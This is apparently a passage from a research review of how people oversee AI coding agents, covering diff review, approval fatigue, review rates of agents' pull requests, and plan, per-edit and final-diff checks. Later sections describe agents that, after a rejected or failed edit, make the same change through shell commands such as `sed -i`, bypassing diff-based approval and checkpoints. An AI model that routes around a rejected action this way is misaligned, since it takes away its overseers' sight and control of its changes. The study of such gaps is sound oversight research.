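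In the same data, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60% (0.913^10 ≈ 0.40). However, a reviewer may have read a file carefully without commenting on it.

### Larger changes hide more defects

The best evidence on how the size of a change affects review comes from Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. In 2017, the study had 50 participants, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two large ones to a text editor written in Java. Participants saw 31 lines of new code in the small change, and 233 and 490 in the large ones. They found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

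Some defects are harder to see than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of mistake across the changes. In the small change, a call passed a column's new position before its old one, but the method expected the old position first. Two calls in the 490-line change also had swapped arguments.

Participants found the mistake in the small change 76% of the time, but found each of the two mistakes in the large change only 32% to 40% of the time. The small change always came first, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants did about equally well whether they reviewed this large change second or third. The mistakes were in different code, however, so those in the large change may simply have been harder to notice.

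This experiment measured how well people reviewed changes of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues' developers found smaller repairs easier to review, but that study didn't test whether they reviewed them better. Participants also found defects faster in the small change, at 15.7 an hour compared with 9.5 in the large ones. The results may overstate how well ordinary reviewers do, because 92 people completed the small review and only 50 finished the experiment.

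Swapped arguments are hard to find because the reviewer has to remember the definition while reading the call. People with better working memory found somewhat more such defects, with a correlation of 0.24. Working memory made no difference to finding defects visible in one place. Review time was more strongly associated with the number of defects people found, perhaps partly because careful people take longer.

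Baum and colleagues tested whether it helps reviewers to see related parts of a change together, as it should if memory is a limit. They gave participants the large changes in different orders, some with related hunks next to each other and others with them scattered. They found no reliable effect on the number of defects found per hour, but they had wanted at least 60 participants for this comparison and got fewer, so they may have missed a modest effect. Of the 50 participants, 26 thought the change with the worse order was more complicated.

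*Does Order Matter?* found that more than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files needed a fix the next time they changed, compared with 35% at ten files and 59% above twenty. These bug-fix data don't show a simple effect of size, and small pull requests may often change code that already had problems. I put much more weight on the experiment, because the researchers knew where the defects were.

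### Do mixed changes make review harder?

A large pull request often combines unrelated work, such as a new feature and a refactoring. Developers commonly advise splitting it up. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice with 28 developers and students. Everyone reviewed the same changes to a small Java game. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and included three planted defects. Half the participants received them as one pull request, and the other half received the feature and the refactoring separately.

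| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the mixed version said that only one class used a certain method, when other classes in the same family used it too. Separation seems to have helped reviewers avoid this kind of confusion, but it didn't help them find real defects.

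Both groups had the same amount of code to read, so the result doesn't conflict with Baum and colleagues' findings on size. It suggests that splitting an agent's patch into two pull requests is no substitute for removing unneeded code.

di Biase and colleagues summarise two eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers who spent longer scanning all the code before looking at details found defects faster. A diff leaves out most of the program, so its reviewers can't scan the whole program in the same way. This may explain some missed defects, although the experiments measured how quickly people found a defect.

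### Would the same happen with agents' code?

These results apply to coding agents only if agents make mistakes like the planted ones. A model could easily write `>` instead of `>=` or swap two arguments. But none of the experiments included a placeholder that had replaced real code, or a guard around code that should have been deleted. A function dropped during a whole-file rewrite would appear as a solid block of removed lines, which might be easier to notice than one wrong symbol.

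The extra lines would also have to take a similar amount of reviewers' attention. The large changes in Baum and colleagues' experiment contained program code, while most extra lines that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were tests and documentation. Fregnan and colleagues note that tests tend to come last alphabetically, and found that tests receive fewer comments. Long tests may therefore take little attention away from the code, but reviewers could easily miss mistakes in the tests.

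Familiarity with the project could also matter. Participants in the experiments on file position and size reviewed code they didn't know. A maintainer reviewing an agent's change may remember an unchanged caller that a stranger wouldn't think to look for. I therefore expect the direction of the size effect to carry over to maintainers more reliably than the detection rates.

Finally, reviewers would have to read an agent's diff much as they read a colleague's. Many say that they don't.

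### How reviewers judge AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited many of them through open-source projects, including some with pull requests from agents, and 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI:

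| Respondents who... | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| start with low or very low trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
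| approve such a change and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

About 65% of respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted AI-written changes more. For a colleague's change, the most common reason for trust was the author's track record. For an AI-written change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the tool's reputation.

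They also wanted different information about AI-written and human-written changes, although the most common request for both was a clear statement of the change's purpose. For AI-written changes, 35.6% wanted a summary of which parts a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human-written changes. For AI-written changes, 33.9% wanted someone to declare that they could explain and maintain the code, compared with 16.3% for human-written changes.

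Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0%, compared with 52.1%), even though they were less willing to rely on tests when approving a change. Some explained that AI-generated tests can be superficial. A test the model wrote may repeat a wrong assumption from the code, so running it can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

Reviewers who rely on their own reasoning can also miss errors, because they have to notice the critical cases themselves. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, most participants missed a simple boundary error when it was in the last file. Lower trust would help only if it made people read more carefully or look beyond the diff.

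The survey can't show whether it does, because it recorded only what people say they do. Asking the same people about human-written and AI-written changes in one questionnaire may also have encouraged them to report a difference.

Experiments that change only the label saying who wrote the code give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues summarise three of them. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In another, 28 students checked AI-generated code more thoroughly in some ways, and repaired it better, when they knew AI had written it.

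In the largest of these studies, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a revision to a piece of code. Telling them that AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but greater complexity made them more likely to accept wrong revisions.

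## How much human review do agents' changes get?

Most pull requests by agents in public projects have no recorded human review. But when a study compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects, human reviewers visibly took part in both about equally often. The amount of review a study finds also depends heavily on whether it counts approvals without comments or only comments.

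### What public records show

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that agents such as Codex, Devin and Copilot had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
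| By both | 4,034 | 12.0% |

People took a visible part in 5,350 of these pull requests, or 15.9%. (The paper's text gives reviews by both as 40.34% of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, but 4,034 is 31.1% of that number.)

The low figure partly reflects which projects the agents worked in. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 of these pull requests with 5,574 that people had opened in the same projects. Human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. They took part in only 10.2% of the agents' other 23,980 pull requests, which were all in projects outside this comparison. Whether a person reviews a change therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the change.

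The kind of human review differed more. In the shared projects, 16.5% of people's pull requests had reviews only from people, compared with 5.7% of agents'. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on people's. Someone could write an instruction like this after reading the diff carefully or after glancing at a failed check. The comments that Duma and colleagues class as human review aren't all careful either, since they include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

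### Why no recorded review doesn't prove that nobody looked

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer approved it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) instead counts any formal review by a person other than the author, which on GitHub can be an approval without a comment. It covers the projects of 224 organisations that develop AI, up to June 2026.

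About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had such a review. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. Far fewer pull requests, 20% to 26%, had a human comment on a specific line. These figures exclude accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, whose changes got much less human review. The estimated share of changes that people review in the same projects therefore ranges from about a quarter to most of them, depending on the measure.

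A maintainer can also read a diff without leaving a record, and the developer who started the agent may check its work before the pull request is opened. Duma and colleagues' count includes pull requests that projects never merged, some of which may not have needed a review.

Researchers have to decide whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' pull requests therefore get more independent review than people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, because the developer didn't write the code but did write the request, and may share any mistaken assumption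 in it.

Review habits may also have changed since 2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that over 50% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. They contrast this with a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more projects now require a review but each review is less thorough.

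A change with a recorded AI review may also have been reviewed by a person. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) note this possibility in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, which studied changes that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer but used data only on AI reviews. Human reviewers may also rely on AI. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. An approval without comments may therefore mean that someone read the diff, read an AI summary of it, or read neither.

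### How do agents' pull requests differ from people's?

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people, using Cliff's delta to measure the differences. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random pull request from the first group has a higher value than a random one from the second, minus the chance that it has a lower value. Zero means no difference, and 1 means that every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second.

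| Measure | Cliff's delta | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | Large |
| Files changed | 0.45 | Medium |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | Medium |
| Lines added | 0.28 | Small |

Ogenrwot and Businge say that people's pull requests were larger than agents' on all four measures. For commits (the saved steps that make up a pull request), this is hard to reconcile with their totals, which average about 18 per agent's pull request and five per person's. A few agents' pull requests with hundreds of commits could raise the average that much, but it is uncertain which group's pull requests typically had more commits.

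The gap is larger for deleted lines than for added ones, which is what would happen if agents avoided deleting code. But the two groups did different tasks, and people may have taken on more of those that involve removing code.

Agents' pull requests are sometimes larger than others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one company, the median pull request labelled as AI-written changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the rest. The difference remained when the study compared pull requests by the same author in the same month.

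A pull request also has a written description, which reviewers often read first. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how well descriptions matched diffs, using shared vocabulary and two models that score similarity of meaning. Agents' descriptions matched slightly better than people's on every measure, averaging 0.94 versus 0.93 on one of the meaning scores.

A description can be inaccurate and still score high on similarity to the diff. If the description says "pass False to process_user for inactive users" but the agent changed the call for active users, the two would still share nearly all their words. Duma and colleagues cite a study in which agents' pull requests with mismatched descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge, so reviewers seem to notice some of these errors.

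### What happens after a reviewer comments

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 GitHub projects. In 6,519 of these conversations a person began the review of an agent's code, and in 116,874 a person began the review of another person's code.

Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. The extra comments don't necessarily mean a closer review. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move unrelated changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

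When conversations about agents' code ended after the first round of human comments, about half led to a related change, much the same as for people's code. As a share of all conversations, though, only 17.5% of those about agents' code ended with a change at that point, compared with 47.6% for people's code, because about two-thirds continued with a reply from the agent. The rate for agents' code fell in later rounds, which suggests that long exchanges with an agent are often unproductive.

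Requests for clarification also made up a smaller share of people's first comments on agents' code (17%) than on code by other people (31%). Reviewers who don't expect a useful answer from an agent may have to work out the reason for a change themselves.

AI reviewers' comments had less effect than people's. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by AI reviewers ended without a reply. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of what people suggested. Counting AI reviews as equal to human ones would therefore overstate how many changes got useful feedback. Some of the rejected suggestions were presumably wrong, so the low adoption rate doesn't show that developers ignored good advice.

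### What happened when a company doubled its output

He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests had the label for AI-written code.

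The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares hide the fact that people reviewed more changes in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company later had about 310, so the shares work out roughly as follows:

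| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled.

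Silent approvals made up about half of this company's pull requests throughout. Duma and colleagues' method would have counted all the silently approved pull requests as having no human review.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes more than others. Pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After June 2025, the labeled ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had begun reviewing. Review fell across all changes, probably because reviewers had too many of them.

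Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI organisations' public projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for the rest. They read this as a sign of reduced attention.

But the median regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code. At 36% to 46% of the old comment rate, that much code would get 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. Some of the added code may also be tests and documentation, as in the patches that Goel and colleagues examined, and tests tend to draw fewer comments.

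### Who does the extra work?

An agent makes a change easier to write but not necessarily easier to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also asked its 239 survey respondents, who were already less trusting of AI-written changes, about their review workload. 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These are respondents' impressions, but He and colleagues' records show a real increase at one company.

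Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for work that a contributor skips and the reviewer must then do, such as explaining the change, testing it or finding someone to maintain it. Many respondents refuse to do this work. Two-thirds want automatic tests to pass before they look at an AI-written change, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% say they apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change.

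The most common reasons respondents gave for postponing or skipping a review were a vague AI-generated description (64.9%), a very large change that the author hasn't divided into parts (51.0%), and missing tests for a change in behaviour (51.0%). Over-editing could therefore affect how well people review a diff and, if it makes the diff large enough, whether they review it at all.

The survey also asked whether people would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its tests. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactorings that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, with 52.3% willing to accept them from a person and 19.7% from AI. Caution makes sense here because a single wrong symbol in a moved function is easy to miss. But the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from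 a person, so the gap probably overstates how much authorship matters.

Some projects now shift part of the review burden back to contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Most of these policies allow AI-assisted changes, but 74% require a person to be involved.

### What do maintainers reject after the tests pass?

If nobody reviews a change, the project depends on its tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied how far tests can replace a reviewer. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 patches by agents running on five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests reject good patches.

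The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written a patch. They also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were too verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. This last problem was more common in GPT-5's patches than in those of the Anthropic models. These results are consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that agents' code is about as necessary as developers', because a necessary line can still be wrong or badly written.

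The maintainers couldn't run tests themselves, and METR told them to ignore whether a patch included new ones. The agents had only one attempt, while a developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the share of rejected patches may well be lower today. The study is still good evidence that human reviewers object to some changes that pass tests, and without review nobody would raise those objections.

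### What merge and revert rates can't show

A high merge rate can mean that the changes are good or that nobody is checking them. At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate changed little while the share of changes with human comments fell by almost half.

Merge rates also depend on which projects agents work in. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares people's and agents' pull requests to files that set up servers and other infrastructure. Within the same project, after adjustment for size, date and the type of infrastructure tool, agents' pull requests were less likely to be merged than people's, by 10.4 percentage points when the agent's involvement was disclosed and 4.0 points when it wasn't. Across projects and without adjustment, 87.4% of undisclosed agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 78.9% of people's and 76.3% of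 disclosed agents'.

Revert rates have a different problem. The share of pull requests that are reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, can fall while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues found that this share fell slightly as output doubled, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But they also estimate that developers' use of AI multiplied their reverts by 1.4 and all their pull requests by 1.8.

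The measure also doesn't show whether AI-written changes were more likely to be undone, because it records whether a pull request is a revert, not whether it was later reverted. Pull requests with the AI label were about six points less likely to be reverts.

Someone also has to notice a fault before they can revert it. A mistake like the wrong `>` in the age check of `users.py` could go unnoticed for months. The developer who finds it will probably correct that one symbol, and the correction won't count as a revert.

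Later pull requests fix some of these cases. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days, and used a language model to check that each one fixed that change. They found such fixes for 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

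The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or type of change, and the pull requests date from the first half of 2025. He and colleagues found no similar increase at their company, but they could only check whether the same author soon opened a bug fix in the same project, which is a much cruder test.

For 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the original change also opened the fix. A person may have noticed the problem and asked the agent to repair it, so this doesn't show that agents find their own mistakes.

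### The edit format is missing from the records

None of these datasets records the edit format, and researchers can't infer it from a pull request's diff. The diff also doesn't show rejected edits.

Some datasets name the agent, but they don't isolate the effect of its edit format. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, for example, 5.5% of Codex's merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 3.5% of GitHub Copilot's. The agents also differed in their models, users and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to edit formats. METR's data can't be used to compare formats either, because all its patches came from a single harness.

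These studies therefore describe the conditions in which the edit format might matter, but they don't measure its effect. Where people comment on only a fifth or a quarter of changes, a silent error that passes the tests has a good chance of reaching the main code unquestioned. To find out whether some formats cause more of these errors in practice, researchers would need harnesses to record the format and every rejected edit with each pull request. They could then check which changes later needed a fix.

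## Should people check the plan, each edit or the final diff?

People should always check the final diff, because checking the plan or each edit doesn't show them every change to the project's files. Approving a plan first takes little effort and can stop an agent from taking the wrong approach. Approving each edit lets a person stop a mistake before it reaches the file, but people tend to click through frequent requests, and an agent can change files without using the edit tool.

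| | Plan | Each edit | Final diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The goal, the files and the steps, usually without code | One proposed change, or a shell command without its effect | The net change to the files, however the agent made it |
| What can still go wrong | Misread plans, copying mistakes, changes nobody planned | Later edits that don't fit earlier ones, changes made through the shell | Defects the reviewer misses, unchanged code that should have changed |
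| Cost in attention | One short document per task | Many small decisions, often in the middle of other work | One reading that grows with the change, and another after each fix |
| Undoing a mistake | Nothing to undo | Easy before the edit; afterwards it depends on how the agent made the change | Easy before the merge, harder once other work depends on it |

None of the studies below compares all three on the same tasks, so the evidence for each has to come from separate sources.

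### Approving a plan before any edit

OpenDev, the open-source agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, gives planning to a separate agent that can read and search files. This planner can't attempt an edit because the harness doesn't give it any writing tools. An earlier version instead switched the main agent into a read-only state, but the agent sometimes failed to switch back and a person had to intervene.

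The planner explores the code and writes a plan with seven parts: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the ways to verify the result, and the risks. The user then approves the plan or asks for a revision, and the main agent starts editing only after approval. For the change to `users.py`, part of the plan might read:

> Files to modify: users.py
>
> Steps: In process_all, pass False as the second argument to process_user for inactive users. Leave the other call unchanged.
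>
> Risks: process_user may not accept a second argument.

The diff would not show the reviewer that risk, so a plan can supply context that the diff lacks. But a plan can't show whether the agent will copy the surrounding lines correctly, and Lyu and colleagues found that an editor can misread even a sound plan.

Planning also takes time that a small change may not justify. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises skipping it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes. A reviewer could read the one-line diff for `users.py` faster than the plan.

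People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This may be partly because users reject some plans just to get a revision, such as an added step. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or whether the approved ones led to better code.

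### Comparing the plan with the diff

A plan can also help check the finished work. In *Harness Handbook*, the planner declares each intended change as "modify", "add" or "remove", and names the file and, where useful, the function. A rename counts as one removal and one addition. A separate executor then carries out the plan, and the declarations are used to check whether it made the intended changes.

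Suppose `users.py` also contains a function called `log_inactive`. The plan is to change `process_all`, but the executor rewrites the whole file and leaves `log_inactive` out:

| Function | Declared | Found in the diff |
|---|---|---|
| `process_all` | Modify | Modified |
| `log_inactive` | Nothing | Removed |

One way to make the comparison is with sets. Let D be the declared changes and A the actual ones:

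- D = {modify `process_all`}
- A = {modify `process_all`, remove `log_inactive`}
- A − D = {remove `log_inactive`}

The difference A − D contains the undeclared deletion. The harness could show the reviewer this one item, which they might otherwise have to find in a long diff. If no test calls `log_inactive`, the tests would not reveal the deletion.

The opposite difference, D − A, contains declared changes that the agent didn't make. If the plan said to remove `log_inactive` and the agent only guarded the call to it, the removal would appear in D − A. The check could therefore expose some cases of deletion avoidance, which ordinary tests rarely detect.

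Checking the result against the plan's declarations would miss mistakes inside a function that the plan allows the agent to modify. If the executor dropped the age check from `process_all`, the result would still match the declaration "modify `process_all`". A harmful deletion that the planner had declared by mistake would also pass.

In the *Harness Handbook* experiment, language models score the quality of the plans. The experiment doesn't measure how many unplanned changes the comparison with the plan catches, or whether it helps a reviewer. The comparison is a reasonable design proposal, but the experiment didn't test it on people.

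### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless and correct to approve, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

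The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic also published the result to support its replacement of most manual approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment concerned shell commands, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for file edits, where a diff gives people something more concrete to check.

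The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Writing `>` instead of `>=` in `users.py` is none of these, so the classifier doesn't replace a code reviewer. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so many people no longer approve edits one by one unless they choose to.

The most detailed evidence on file edits comes from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 Microsoft developers who used Cursor's agent on 33 open issues. The developers followed the agent's work live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They reviewed the diffs after 67% of those responses and rejected changes 10% of the time. In one example, a developer noticed that the agent had wrongly altered a function call, rejected that part, and went on to the five remaining changes.

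These developers read far more than you would expect from a 97% approval rate. But they knew researchers were watching, and most had never used such an agent before. Their habits could well have changed after a few months of daily use.

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully checked all or nearly all of the agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The actions included reading secrets, changing deployment settings and running destructive commands, so the results apply more to permissions than to ordinary code edits.

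For four of the seven types of action, developers who inspected diffs gave approval without close review less often than developers who didn't inspect them. This may be because a diff gives developers something to check, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or because cautious people both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it doesn't prove that users trust the agent. Refusing a change also doesn't always stop it, because agents typically look for another way to reach the same goal. If a person rejects an edit because the change itself is wrong, the agent may try to make the same change with a shell command.

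Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the agent and interrupting it takes fewer clicks than approving each step, but the person has to notice problems without a prompt.

### Changes that bypass the edit tool

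When an agent calls its edit tool, the harness has the old and new text and can show the user a diff. A shell command can change the same file, but the approval request usually shows only the command. Someone who knows `sed` and what is on line 5 can work out what `sed -i '5s/(user)/(user, False)/' users.py` should do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show which files the script will change.

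*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Uninformative approval requests played a part in 31 of them and automatic approval in 80. The paper argues that the two are connected, because people who get many requests they can't judge tend to turn them off.

Agents can also resort to the shell because the edit tool has failed. *Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) analysed public records of PAUSE, a system that holds an agent at its first call to the edit tool and gives it a plan. PAUSE was never triggered in 239 of 500 runs with the Pi harness, yet 136 of those 239 changed an existing Python file.

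In 128 of the 136 runs, an edit-tool call on one of the changed files had failed, nearly always because the model supplied plain text where Pi's tool expected a structured object. In 90 runs, the agent followed the failed edit with a shell command that appears to write to the same file. For example, after three identical errors on one file in the Django web framework, the agent ran two `sed -i` commands on it.

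Most of these shell edits are inferred from the commands, because the records contain no copy of the files at each step. The evidence is stronger in seven runs, where the agent read the same lines just before and just after the command and the text had changed. The shell doesn't account for every gap, because in 14 of the 136 runs the edit tool had worked, apparently on files in folders that PAUSE's rule didn't cover.

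PAUSE delivers a plan to the model and has no human approval step, but an approval request tied to the edit tool would have the same gap. The edit format therefore affects human oversight indirectly, because a model that has trouble with a format may switch to another way of editing, where the user sees a command instead of a diff, or sees nothing.

The choice of route also affects how easily the user can undo a change. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and can restore the files to that state, but checkpoints cover only changes made with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic, restoring a checkpoint generally doesn't undo changes made with commands such as `sed -i`, and it leaves most edits by subagents in place. Changes made by a planner-and-editor split built from subagents may therefore be harder to undo than a single agent's. Anthropic advises people to keep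 using Git for permanent history.

The final diff includes changes made through the shell, because Git compares the files themselves. New files appear once someone adds them to Git. The diff leaves out files that Git ignores and effects outside the project, such as deleted database records. For those, checking the action before approving it may be the reviewer's only chance to prevent damage.

### Small steps or the whole change?

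The case for small, visible edits is that people find a larger share of the defects when they have less to read, as they did in Baum and colleagues' experiment. A developer who sees a mistake early can also stop the agent before it writes more code that depends on the mistake.

Reviewers who check each edit separately may miss a mistake that is visible only when two edits appear together. Suppose an agent deletes the age check from `process_all` and writes that the calling code will do the check instead. Twenty requests later, it edits the calling code without adding the check. Each edit looks reasonable on its own. The final diff shows both, so an attentive reviewer can see that the check was removed and not replaced.

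The experimental evidence doesn't directly settle whether people should check the plan, each edit or the final diff. Baum and colleagues used a small change that was complete in itself, whereas an agent's edit may be only one of twenty that make up a change. They also tested showing related parts of a change together, but the results were inconclusive.

Kumar and colleagues found some support for reviewing work in pieces larger than a single edit but smaller than the final diff. Developers who gave the agent one subtask at a time, and moved on when they were satisfied, solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. The first group also did more work, writing an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with the second group's seven.

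There were few developers, and they chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect easier issues or better knowledge of the code. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models can complete much larger tasks unaided. The result also concerns finished subtasks. A developer who has just defined a subtask knows what its diff should contain, unlike someone asked to approve the latest in a long series of edits.

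This makes reviewing a diff after each subtask better than approving each edit in advance, at least for code that Git can restore. Approval requests make most sense before actions that are hard to undo. Keeping them rare should also help people take them seriously, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse requests as they saw more of them.

### Making the final diff easier to check

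Reviewers' attention may fade at the final diff too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in 2025. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

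Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so a general drop in standards is unlikely, but the agents may still have improved.

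Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. The agent could reduce this work by saving each fix as its own commit. Git can then show exactly what has changed since the reviewer last looked, including any edits outside the intended place.

Separate commits could also help with moved code. If an agent moves `process_all` to `batch.py` in one commit and changes the call in the next, the second diff contains one removed line and one added line. A program can check that the first commit moved the function without altering it. The reviewer should still look at the combined diff, since a later commit may undo a correct change from an earlier one.

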